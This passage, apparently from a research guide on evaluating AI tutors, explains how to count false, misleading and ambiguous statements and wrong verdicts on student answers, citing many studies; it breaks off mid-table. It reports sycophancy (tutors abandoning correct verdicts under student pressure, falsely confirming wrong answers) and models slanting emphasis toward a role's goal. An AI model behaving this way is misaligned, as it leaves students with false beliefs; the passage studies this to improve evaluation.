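Both methods assume that the conversations are independent, but the 70 students in the physics trial's treatment group had about a dozen conversations each. A second conversation with the same student adds less information than one with a new student. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study many patients from the same clinic. They divide the sample size by a "design effect", which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average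 number of cases per group and ρ measures how similar cases in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical).

Weijers and colleagues did not publish a value of ρ, but the table shows how different values of ρ would affect the margin of error around a rate of 20%, assuming that the 293 conversations came from all 70 students.

| Similarity within students (ρ) | Margin with 293 conversations | Margin with 822 conversations |
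|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.6 points | ±2.7 points |
| 0.1 | ±5.3 points | ±3.9 points |
| 0.3 | ±6.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| 1 | ±9.4 points | ±9.4 points |

If conversations with the same student are very similar, grading the remaining 529 adds little. Grading one or two conversations from each of many students is better. Conversations about the same physics question probably resemble each other too, and the trial had only 30 questions. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for such similarity tripled the margin of error.

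If graders find no errors in n independent messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of the 95% interval. This is because the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n when the true rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 messages without an error, the true rate could be 3%, and about 30% of twelve-message conversations would then contain an error. The human tutors in the LearnLM trial found no harmful content in 3,617 messages, which puts the upper limit at about one message in 1,200.

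The 3/n rule also assumes that graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its report that there was none. If graders catch only half of a tutor's errors, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

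## Deciding that a statement is definitively wrong

A statement is definitively wrong if it is false in its context on every reasonable reading. The same sentence can be true in one problem and false in another. For example, "The ball's acceleration is constant" is true of a thrown ball in flight if you ignore air resistance, but false once the ball hits the floor. A statement is not definitively wrong if a physicist could defend it under an assumption that fits the problem. Such a statement may still mislead the student, but it belongs in a different category.

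Without published examples from the physics trial, anyone who wants to repeat its count needs a written test. Good practice in marking physics and checking facts suggests six steps:

1. Restate the statement so that it makes sense on its own. "It's zero there" becomes "the ball's speed is zero at the top of its path".
2. Settle the assumptions, such as friction, the frame of reference, the temperature, the organism and the level of the course. "Red blood cells have no nucleus" is true of humans but false of chickens. Simplifications that the course itself teaches should not count as errors.
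3. Compare the statement with a reference solution, a textbook or another source. If they differ, look closer before marking anything.
4. Recompute every number, including units and powers of ten, and allow for rounding.
5. Check the statement against the tutor's earlier messages. If two statements about the same situation contradict each other, at least one is wrong.
6. Record the tutor's exact words, the type of error and how serious it is.

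A question about a swimming pool shows why the assumptions come before the comparison. It is one of those that Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, used to compare the marks of five language models with those of human markers. The pool measures 28.0 by 8.5 metres and is 1.8 metres deep, and the question asks for the total force on the bottom. The official answer is 28 million newtons. Suppose a tutor says that the water pushes on the bottom with a force of about 4.2 million newtons. That looks badly wrong, but the official answer includes the weight of the air above the pool:

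water only: 17,640 Pa × 238 m² ≈ 4.2 million N

water and air: (17,640 Pa + 101,325 Pa) × 238 m² ≈ 28 million N

The tutor's sentence is correct because it mentions only the water. The decision would be harder if the tutor had called 4.2 million newtons the total force. The human markers gave that answer no marks, but physicists often quote pressures relative to the atmosphere, so a careful grader might call the statement ambiguous.

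For the fifth step, Tufino and colleagues report an example from their tests on relative motion. One item asks how an apple falling from a tree moves, as seen from a train that is accelerating at that moment. GPT-5.2 explained why the apple would move in a straight line with constant acceleration, then concluded that the path must be a parabola because the apple is a projectile. These claims contradict each other, so a grader can tell that one is false before knowing which. Which one is false depends on what is assumed about the train's initial motion. The path is straight if the train starts from rest as the apple falls, and curved if the train is already moving.

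### Types of error and how serious they are

A list of error types can help graders notice more errors. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists to sort the errors in AI answers about research papers into 20 patterns. Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers. They noticed incorrect and incomplete answers unaided, but the list seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. Expertise also helped graders notice errors. In one answer about equipment tests, a scientist saw that the order of events was wrong, while a model developer had noted only that the answer lacked detail.

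*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, groups wrong, incomplete and inconsistent content together as factual failures. That makes sense for improving a chatbot, but the category is too broad for measuring the rate of definitively wrong statements, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Graders who want that rate should record omissions separately.

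Graders also need a rule for doubtful cases. *AutoData* (2026), a paper on choosing training text for language models, includes instructions for a model that marks factual errors in documents. The model must list only errors it is confident about, quote the exact words, and list faulty reasoning from correct facts separately. This kind of rule lowers the measured error rate because every doubtful statement counts as correct. If graders could mark those statements "unsure" instead, a second grader could settle them.

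Two grades of severity are often enough: minor for a slip that leaves the reasoning intact, and major for a false concept, assumption or method. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale for solutions to olympiad physics problems, scoring each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Any scale involves judgement, as the disagreement over the wrong plate separation in the study by Donaldson and colleagues showed. It is therefore safer to decide whether a statement is false before deciding how much it matters, so that readers can leave out the minor errors.

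The table applies the steps to five statements. The rocket and sugar examples restate answers from ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, that Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt report in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*. The other three are made up.

| Tutor's statement | What decides it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Physics: "The rocket's engine pushes at right angles to its original path, so its speed stays constant." | The question gives the thrust a fixed direction, so the rocket speeds up. Its speed would stay constant only if the thrust kept turning to stay at right angles to the motion. | Wrong, major |
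| Physics: "After falling for 3 seconds from rest, the stone moves at 28.4 m/s." | Recomputing gives 9.8 × 3 = 29.4 m/s. The method is right. | Wrong, minor |
| Chemistry: "You added water to the sugar solution, but half a litre of it still contains as many sugar molecules." | The whole solution has as many molecules as before, but they are now spread through more water, so half a litre contains fewer. | Wrong, major |
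| Chemistry: "This water has a pH of 6.6, and it is neutral." | Neutral water has a pH of 7 at 25 °C, but the problem says the water is at 50 °C, where neutral water has a pH of about 6.6. | Correct |
| Biology: "Plants photosynthesise by day and respire only at night." | Any biology textbook explains that plants respire all the time. | Wrong, major |

The rocket statement is false. Wheeler and colleagues point out that it would be true of a rocket using its thrust to stay in orbit around a planet, another common type of question, but a grader should not accept it on those grounds because the student asked about this rocket. The pH statement is correct because its assumption comes from the problem.

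### AI feedback in the German Physics Olympiad

In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to feedback that GPT-4o had given students. They invited everyone registered for the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, to practise on a website with six problems. For each problem, students typed their approach, read feedback of up to 100 words, revised their work and received feedback again.

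The researchers tried hard to prevent errors. For every problem, they wrote a detailed scheme of what a good solution contains and included it in GPT-4o's instructions. In one problem, a lump of clay hits a charged ball and sticks to it, and the two slide towards a second charged ball that can't move. Students have to find the smallest distance between the balls. The scheme explained that the collision conserves momentum but not kinetic energy, and that the remaining kinetic energy then turns into electrical potential energy. It also stated the assumptions, such as treating the balls as points, and gave the equations. The first one gives the speed u of the clay and ball after the collision:

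m(clay) × v = (m(clay) + m(ball)) × u

Maus and a graduate student assistant independently checked the feedback for errors, then discussed their findings until they agreed on a judgement. They counted feedback as incorrect if it contained any error in physics or mathematics. The paper reports only the joint judgement, so we don't know how often the two disagreed at first.

They found 14 errors in 13 of 64 cases (20%). A case is all the feedback one student received on one problem. The Wilson interval for this rate is about 12% to 32%, but the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the 64 cases came from only 38 students. More than half the cases came from the first problem, where 9 of 36 (25%) contained an error, compared with 4 of 28 (14%) on the other five problems combined.

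Maus and colleagues treated calculation errors as minor. The major errors were missing or incorrect terms, incorrect physical concepts or assumptions, unsuitable strategies, and telling students that a correct alternative approach was wrong. For example, feedback on the clay problem would have a missing term if it left the ball's mass out of the right-hand side of the equation. Maus and colleagues don't report how many of the 14 errors were of each type, except that two were rejections of correct work.

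Even though the students had chosen to enter a physics competition, they hardly seemed to notice the errors. After each problem, they rated their agreement that the feedback appeared factually correct on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.4. To compare correct and incorrect feedback, the researchers used only the first problem, so that each student counted once. The 27 students who received correct feedback gave it an average rating of 4.3, and the 9 who received incorrect feedback gave it 4.0. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), but with so few students, a true difference of a whole point would also be compatible with the data. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments, but comments were optional, so others may have noticed errors without reporting them.

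### How reference solutions help and mislead

The schemes meant to keep GPT-4o accurate probably contributed to some of its errors. In both cases where it rejected correct work, the student had chosen unusual axes, which change how the equations look but not the physical result. One of these students gave the feedback the lowest rating for correctness and explained that their y-axis ran parallel to the electric field. Maus and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes push students towards a single standard solution. Students complained twelve times that the feedback didn't adapt enough to their approach.

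A reference solution can mislead a grader in the same way, though it also saves the grader the time of solving the problem first and exposes wrong answers that look plausible. Yeadon and colleagues measured both effects by having language models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, first without the official solution and then with it. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three human markers provided marks for comparison.

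| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Average marking error, as a share of the available marks | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Answers with no marks from the humans and full marks from all five models | 13 | 2 |
| Answers with full marks from the humans and no marks from all five models | 9 | 12 |

The solution clearly helped the models catch wrong answers. The rise from 9 to 12 wrongly rejected answers is too small to be sure of, and it may also come from the instructions, which told the models to mark strictly when they had the solution. But these mistakes are of a familiar type. One question asks how many yards longer a 100-metre field is than a 100-yard one. All five models rejected 9.361, which is more exact than the official answer of 9.4. They also rejected reasonable estimates and correct explanations that used unexpected wording.

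Wrong reference solutions increase marking error much more. When the researchers altered the official answers, for example by flipping a sign or moving the decimal point, the average marking error rose to about 32%. On five longer questions, all five models gave no marks to answers that the humans had marked as fully correct. People may be harder to mislead, but we can't tell from this study, because the human markers always had the true official answer.

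Graders can keep most of the benefit of a reference solution by judging the tutor's reasoning before they look at the solution. If the two disagree, the grader should check whether the tutor used different axes, another method or a different assumption, and whether the reference itself is right. Xu and colleagues similarly scored each step as right or wrong within the derivation it belonged to, because many physics problems can be solved in several valid ways. Agreeing on acceptable answers in advance also helps. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), a test of research-level physics, experts specified how far a number could be off and which forms of an answer were equivalent.

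For the tutor itself, Maus and colleagues suggest adding more solution routes to the schemes. Another option is to check first whether a student is following the standard route and, if not, let the model reason without the scheme. They expect feedback without a scheme to contain more errors.

### Where false statements come from

Graders can search more efficiently if they know how false statements arise, and diagrams are one of the main causes. *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (Syal, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on textbook physics problems. The chatbots solved 96% of the problems that had only text but 74% of those that needed a diagram. The two sets contained different problems, and the researchers used different model versions for some of them, so the diagrams may not explain the whole gap.

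A follow-up test gave stronger evidence. The researchers asked each chatbot to describe the figure, corrected any mistakes in the description without giving hints about the physics, and asked for the solution again. The chatbots then solved all 17 problems they had got wrong purely by misreading a figure. They might have solved some of these on a second attempt anyway, but probably not all 17.

Tufino and colleagues coded each response's description of the picture, its physics, and whether its final answer followed from its reasoning, so that they could tell misread pictures from faulty physics. Every wrong answer from Gemini 3 Flash came from a misread picture. In the item about a drone crossing a river, GPT-5.2 misread the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction of travel, then applied the correct physics to this wrong path. A grader who read only the transcript would find nothing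 wrong with such an explanation, so graders need to see every picture the tutor was given.

Models can make wrong assumptions on questions without a picture, or in addition to misreading one. On the drone item, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes assumed that boats are generally slower than drones. A question's wording can also lead to a wrong assumption. One item described a reference frame as "comoving" with an object, and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only 3% of attempts, apparently because it interpreted the word in a specialised sense. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the score rose to 80%.

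On harder problems, too, models often go wrong before they start calculating. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to olympiad problems by the type of error:

| Type of error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the physical situation | 31% |
| Applying a physical law wrongly | 25% |
| Algebra or symbols | 18% |
| Incomplete derivation | 13% |
| Misreading geometry or a figure | 8% |
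| Arithmetic | 6% |

In one solution, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, so it missed one of two correct answers. These problems are much harder than those in an introductory course, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary tutoring. But an early mistake like this can make every later line false even if the algebra is correct. Graders should mark the first false statement and label the ones that follow from it, because otherwise one wrong assumption could look like several errors.

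Calculation errors make up a larger share of the mistakes on easier problems. Of the 12 mistakes that Syal and colleagues found in 300 answers to text-only problems, 8 were computational. Calculation errors are also the easiest to confirm, since a grader needs only a calculator.

Finally, a model can repeat the misconceptions of students. Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, found that ChatGPT often described the theory correctly but applied it wrongly, in many of the same ways as students. In one example, a hockey puck sliding without friction is kicked at right angles to its path. ChatGPT added the puck's old speed to the speed from the kick, as many students do. With speeds of 3 m/s and 4 m/s, that would give 7 m/s instead of the correct √(3² + 4²) = 5 m/s. In another attempt, it treated the brief kick as a lasting force that made the puck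 move in a curve.

This seems to be less common in newer models. Tufino and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models chose a wrong option, it was often not the one students most often chose. The models also tended to repeat the same wrong option, while students' mistakes were more varied. But the two studies used different tests. ChatGPT may have learned some of the students' mistakes from online discussions of the Force Concept Inventory, which was not possible with the newer test because it was unpublished. Many items on the newer test also depend on pictures, which makes misreadings more likely.

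## Deciding that a true statement is misleading

A misleading statement is likely to leave the student being tutored with a false belief, even though it is not definitively wrong. To find one, a grader has to work out what that student will conclude from the tutor's words, because checking them against a textbook is not enough.

Weijers and colleagues don't describe the question behind their sled sentence, so suppose that a rope pulling a sled across frictionless ice snaps, and the student has to describe the sled's path. The tutor says that the sled "goes in a straight line for a moment". That is true, because the sled moves in a straight line during that moment and keeps doing so afterward. But the words "for a moment" will probably lead the student to conclude that the sled then curves or slows down.

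This conclusion repeats the misconception from the rising-ball problem. The student imagines that the rope's pull stays inside the sled and gradually runs out, but under Newton's first law a moving object needs no push to keep going. If the student already believed that a push stays in an object and fades, the tutor now seems to agree.

### How a true sentence can suggest something false

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners work out what a speaker suggests from what the speaker says. In one example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker suggests, without saying so, that the friend might be tempted to steal. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

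Listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. They expect a reply to be true, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. The basic idea is older than Grice. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's 1867 remark that someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker didn't see all of them, since he would probably have said so if he had.

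A student can reason about the sled in the same way. If the sled kept going straight, the tutor would have had no reason to add "for a moment", and a helpful tutor would have said that it keeps going. The student can therefore conclude that something must change afterwards.

Grice pointed out that a speaker can say something true while implying something false, which is why a fact-check misses the sled sentence. A speaker can also cancel an implied meaning (an "implicature") by adding a clause. If the tutor had said that the sled goes straight for a moment "and for every moment after that, until something pushes it", the false suggestion would disappear. Replacing words with synonyms usually doesn't help. "Briefly" or "at first" would also suggest that the sled later changes direction.

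Grice was describing speakers who expect their listeners to work out what they mean, but a grader doesn't need to decide whether a language model expects anything. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) has a model judge look for "paltering", defined as technically true statements that intentionally leave out key context. A rubric for tutors should not require intent, because a grader can't determine it from a transcript and the student ends up with the same false belief either way.

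Implicature also doesn't account for every misleading statement. In the rising-ball problem, the word "momentum" misleads because of what the student already believes, and the grader has to know about that belief to recognize that the word is misleading.

### A working test

In both kinds of case, graders can ask whether a student at this level who holds this misconception would probably draw a false conclusion that matters for the question.

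"This level" and "this misconception" mean that the grader judges the sentence by how a particular student would read it. The student's wrong answer and written explanation are the best evidence of what they believe. "Probably" means more likely than not, because almost any sentence can be misunderstood by a reader who tries. The grader should write the false conclusion as a full sentence, such as "the sled will start to curve", and shouldn't mark the statement as misleading if they can't. The conclusion matters if it would lead the student to a wrong answer on this question or another one about the same concept.

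Many incomplete statements are harmless by this test. "Gravity slows the ball by 9.8 m/s every second" leaves out that gravity weakens with height. A student might conclude that gravity is equally strong everywhere, but over the few metres a ball rises, the difference is too small to affect the answer.

Graders should also read the rest of the message, because a later sentence may cancel the false suggestion. Ideally, they decide before reading the student's reply and record the reply separately. A reply such as "so then it turns?" can confirm that the statement misled the student.

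The sled sentence misleads by implying a limit. The table shows six other ways a sentence can mislead. Its six sentences are made up, but the beetles come from an example in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020).

| Kind | Topic and student's belief | Tutor's sentence | Likely false conclusion | Clause that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Chemistry: gas in a sealed steel flask. The student measures temperature in °C. | "If you double the temperature, the pressure doubles." | Heating the gas from 20 °C to 40 °C doubles its pressure. | "as long as you measure the temperature in kelvin" |
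| Overgeneralisation | Chemistry: magnesium in dilute hydrochloric acid. The student thinks all metals behave alike. | "Metals react with this acid to give hydrogen." | Copper will fizz too. | "if they are more reactive than hydrogen, which copper isn't" |
| Analogy pushed too far | Physics: two identical bulbs, one after the other in a circuit. The student thinks bulbs use up current. | "The battery feeds the bulbs the way a water main feeds the houses on a street." | Less current reaches the second bulb, so it is dimmer. | "except that bulbs take only energy, and all the current returns to the battery" |
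| Purpose language | Biology: brown beetles on brown ground. The student thinks animals change because they need to. | "The beetles are brown in order to hide from birds." | Green beetles turned brown when they needed to hide. | "because birds ate more of the green ones, and the brown survivors passed on their colour" |
| Everyday word with a technical meaning | Biology: finches in a drought. The student thinks "fit" means strong and healthy. | "The fittest finches survived." | The most athletic birds survived. | "meaning those whose beaks could crack the seeds that were left" |
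| Emphasis on the wrong factor | Physics: a truck hits a car. The student thinks heavier objects push harder. | "The car's speed changes far more because the truck is so much heavier." | The truck pushes on the car harder than the car pushes on the truck. | "even though they push on each other equally hard" |

The gas sentence is true if "temperature" means temperature in kelvin, which is measured from absolute zero. Heating the gas from 20 °C to 40 °C takes it from 293 K to 313 K, so the pressure rises by only about 7%. The sentence about metals is acceptable, like "birds fly", because general statements of this form allow exceptions. But if the student had asked about copper, the same sentence would be a wrong answer.

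### Overgeneralisation

Overgeneralisation is the kind of misleading statement that researchers have measured most thoroughly in language models, although in summaries of research rather than in tutoring. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that went further than the originals. For example, "many patients" became "patients", a past result became a present-tense fact, or a finding became a recommendation.

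One study found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. In its summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the 26 weeks and the other treatments.

The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

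| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most of the models overgeneralised more when asked to be accurate, so a tutor's developers can't assume that such an instruction will prevent it. But Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes in wording and didn't check whether the broader claims were false. They also tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

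A broad sentence misleads only if the reader takes it broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research findings, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and asked them to rate how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". When a finding had no qualifier, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings were about 0.5 points lower.

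This suggests that expert graders may overlook some misleading generalisations because they automatically read them more narrowly than a student would. The gap was modest, and the findings came from psychology and medicine, so the gap between a physics graduate student and a first-year student may be larger or smaller. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than laypeople. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the version without a qualifier in 52% of responses, though only 6% of the people preferred it.

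### Analogies, purposes and emphasis

An analogy can mislead because of what it leaves out. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), Shao, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 analogies for concepts in high-school physics and biology, and judged only 16 of them correct. They then gave textbook explanations of four concepts to 44 students at a Chinese high school, half of whom also received an analogy for each concept.

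The analogy for the immune response contained no errors, but it covered only the step in which plasma cells release antibodies and left out the earlier step in which cells such as B cells recognise a foreign substance. On one question about the immune response, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower among students who had the analogy, and their wrong answers suggested that some of them believed plasma cells do the recognising. The difference is only about six students, so chance may explain part of it, and the same group did better on the biology questions overall. But two students said in interviews that they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear, which fits the mistake.

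A physics teacher whom Shao and colleagues interviewed recommended using an analogy for only part of a concept. Falling dominoes illustrate a nuclear chain reaction well, for example, but no everyday object corresponds to the conversion of mass into energy. A grader can likewise check whether the tutor showed where the analogy stops applying, and whether the student's question goes beyond that point.

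Purpose language is harder to judge because biologists use it legitimately. Kampourakis argues that "we have a heart in order to pump blood" is a proper explanation if it means that natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood. It is a mistake if it means that someone designed the heart, or that it appeared because animals needed one. The words are the same in each case, so a grader who marks every "in order to" as misleading will mark some correct explanations. The grader has to judge how this particular student will think the heart came about.

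A purpose sentence can also overgeneralise. *Implicit associations of teleology and essentialism concepts with genetics concepts* gives the example "birds have wings in order to fly", which is not true of ostriches. Graders may miss such sentences if they hurry. According to *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, even physical scientists accept more unwarranted purpose explanations when they work quickly.

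Emphasis on the wrong factor is probably the easiest kind of misleading explanation to miss, since every fact may be present and correct. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. The models summarised them once under neutral instructions and once in a role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. With a goal, they rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts than they did under neutral instructions, but they tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe them more positively.

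The tutor in the physics trial also had a goal, which was to persuade students, so it might have stressed whatever made the correct option sound convincing, even if that wasn't the real reason it was correct. This is only a possibility, because Giannouris and colleagues studied advice rather than teaching, and measured changes in wording rather than what readers concluded.

### Errors that students can and can't spot

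The most useful study of insufficient explanations comes from statistics rather than science. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, November 2025) reports on feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock exam at LMU Munich. The exam had 38 exercises, and GPT-4 received the instructors' solutions along with each student's answer.

One of the researchers, who also marks the real exam, read all the feedback, and a second checked the pieces the first had flagged. They found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 pieces (7%). They counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse students in their first statistics course, so this rate combines false statements with misleading ones and includes wrongly translated words. It may be too low, because the second researcher didn't look for errors the first had missed.

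The researchers then distinguished errors that students could easily spot from convincing errors that they could hardly identify. The easily spotted errors included rejecting "0.3021 euros" because the solution gave "30 cents", which happened ten times, and adding birds and fish to a question about dogs and cats. These errors can frustrate or distract students, but most should realise that something is wrong.

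The convincing errors were misleading or false explanations of statistical concepts. Many were merely insufficient, meaning that, according to the researchers, an instructor would have explained the point differently or added something. In six cases, for example, the feedback didn't distinguish properly between two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's. One student read that both measure the relationship between two continuous variables, such as height and weight, and were therefore unsuitable for the question. Both can be used for continuous variables, but Spearman's also works for ranked data, such as school grades. The student would probably conclude that it doesn't, which adding "although Spearman's also works for ranks" would have prevented.

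In eight other cases, the tutor confused ranked categories with categories that have no order, such as eye colour. One student read that the median can be estimated for either type "as long as the data can be ordered". That condition excludes eye colour, but a beginner could easily conclude that eye colours have a median.

The researchers didn't report how many of the 167 errors were convincing, and they judged what students would notice without testing it. Still, the distinction explains why misleading statements deserve a separate count. A student who knows some of the material may catch a false statement, but can't catch a misleading one in the same way because it contains nothing false.

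### When a simplification becomes misleading

Teachers may object that all teaching simplifies, so calling a statement misleading is a matter of taste. Even the corrected sentence about gas pressure is only approximately true, because real gases deviate from the rule at high pressure. Keith Taber (2000), in *Finding the optimum level of simplification*, accepts that teachers must always compromise between the depth they would like and what pupils can understand in the time available.

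Some simplifications cause trouble later, but a harmless one leaves the student able to answer the next question correctly. Taber (2006), in *Towards a Curriculum Model of the Nature of Science*, similarly says a simplified account should be "intellectually honest" and a suitable basis for further learning.

One simplification that fails is the school chemistry account of the ionic bond, the kind that holds table salt together. Many students learn that it forms when one atom gives an electron to another. Taber (2004) describes the usual school account as widespread but inconsistent with science and a poor basis for progress. Suppose the next question is about making salt by mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hydroxide and evaporating the water. The sodium and chloride ions are already in the two solutions, so no electron passes from sodium to chlorine. A student who thinks the transfer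 is the bond can't explain that the attraction between the oppositely charged ions holds the salt together. By contrast, Taber says teachers can simplify photosynthesis without much difficulty and still prepare students for later courses.

This reply still requires some judgement, because someone has to choose the next question. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, but they aren't misleading in a first mechanics course. Taber, in *a treatment honed for students at a particular stage in their learning*, calls the right level of simplification partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one. People have to decide what counts as the essence of an idea, but they can test what students of a given age learn from a simplified version.

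Graders can decide less subjectively whether a true statement is misleading if they agree in advance on a few follow-up questions for each concept. Concept inventories are a good source of these questions, and the paired test questions in the physics trial are an example. If many of the statements marked as misleading or ambiguous in that trial were harmless simplifications, that would help explain why they had no clear effect on students' later answers.

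Repairs also make replies longer. Students in the trial complained about lengthy replies, and a tutor that adds every possible condition would make this worse. The tutor should add only the conditions that the particular student needs.

### Separating ambiguous from misleading statements

The graders in the physics trial put misleading and ambiguous statements in one category, although they are different problems. An ambiguous statement has more than one reasonable reading. "It's zero at the top" is true if "it" means the ball's speed and false if it means the acceleration. The sled sentence has one clear meaning, which is true, but it is misleading because it suggests something false.

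An ambiguous statement is misleading if the student is likely to choose the false reading. Other students may choose the true one, or notice the ambiguity and ask what the tutor meant. The paper doesn't report how many of the marked conversations in the trial contained only harmless ambiguities. If half did, the share with a misleading statement would fall from 37% to about 18%.

The 37% may also be too low. The paper mentions no written test for what a student would infer, so the graders may have missed some true statements with false implications.

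A better rubric would have separate boxes for the two problems. For an ambiguous statement, the grader would write down both readings and apply the test to the one this student would probably choose. Writing down the false conclusion each time would also give another grader a specific claim to agree or disagree with.

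## Checking the tutor's verdicts on student answers

A tutor that replies "Exactly right!" is making a factual claim that the student's answer is correct. Suppose a student says that two forces act on a thrown ball as it rises, gravity and a push from the hand, and the tutor replies, "Exactly right! Gravity slows the ball as it rises." The tutor has wrongly confirmed that the hand is still pushing the ball. A grader who checks only scientific statements will miss this error, because the only such statement in the reply is the one about gravity, which is correct.

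To catch a wrong verdict, the grader can restate it as a full sentence, such as "gravity and a push from the hand both act on the ball", and check that sentence like any other. None of the six criteria in the physics trial covered verdicts, so it isn't clear whether its graders counted a wrong verdict as a wrong statement.

A tutor can tell a student that a wrong answer is right (a false confirmation) or that a right answer is wrong (a false rejection). GPT-4o falsely rejected two Physics Olympiad solutions that used unusual axes. A tutor gives way when it abandons a correct verdict because the student insists without offering a good reason. Researchers usually call this sycophancy. It leads to a false confirmation if the student was defending a wrong answer, and to a false rejection if the student was doubting a right one.

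### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Every clear verdict belongs in one of four cells. In this invented example, a tutor judges 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

| | Tutor confirms | Tutor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student is right | 891 | 9 (false rejections) | 900 |
| Student is wrong | 40 (false confirmations) | 60 | 100 |

The tutor's verdict is correct for 951 of the 1,000 answers, an overall accuracy of 95%. Yet it approves 40 of the 100 wrong answers, a false confirmation rate of 40%. Overall accuracy is high mainly because 900 of the answers were right, so even a tutor that approved every answer would score 90%.

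The same tutor does much worse with students who make more mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the tutor's error rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same, it would approve 200 wrong answers and its accuracy would fall to about 80%. Of its confirmations, 29% would be false, compared with 4% in the table. Graders should therefore report false confirmations as a share of wrong answers and false rejections as a share of right ones. They also need enough wrong answers to measure the false confirmation rate, and a random sample of 100 answers from this log would contain only about ten wrong ones.

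Feedback also seems to go wrong most often when the student's answer is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reports that in the statistics exam at LMU Munich, 137 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback were on wrong answers and 30 were on right ones. These counts include every kind of error, not only wrong verdicts.

### How well models judge a student's work

Early results were poor. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) connected four language models to older tutoring programs, mostly for mathematics, that already recorded which steps were correct, and asked the models whether individual steps were right. No model caught more than half of the wrong steps in any of the three groups of programs, so random guessing would have done at least as well.

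In one group, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 92% of the right steps but also 89% of the wrong ones, so its approval barely helped tell them apart. In another, GPT-4o accepted only 28% of the right steps and 57% of the wrong ones. The format may have caused some of these failures, since the models had to infer the purpose of each button and text box from a code-like description of the screen.

Newer models do far better when the work is tidy. Apostolakis and colleagues took typed statics solutions, planted one error in each, and had a simulated student ask, "Is my work correct?" The thirteen models tested called the faulty work correct in only 30 of 2,795 replies (about 1%). But the error was nearly always in the first or second step, and real students' work is often handwritten, out of order and wrong in several places. Apostolakis and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound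 on how well these models detect errors.

Judging an answer is harder when a student can take several valid routes. The most detailed evidence comes from propositional logic, not science. Students in this subject derive a conclusion from given statements using a fixed set of rules, so a computer can list every valid next step. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) took 516 unfinished proofs from a university course. Playing the student, each of seven models wrote a next step for every proof, then gave feedback on that step under three conditions. This produced 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 solution–feedback pairs.

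The models correctly identified nearly all of the steps on the shortest route to the conclusion. They were much less accurate on valid steps that didn't shorten the proof and on wrong steps.

| Model | Valid but longer steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
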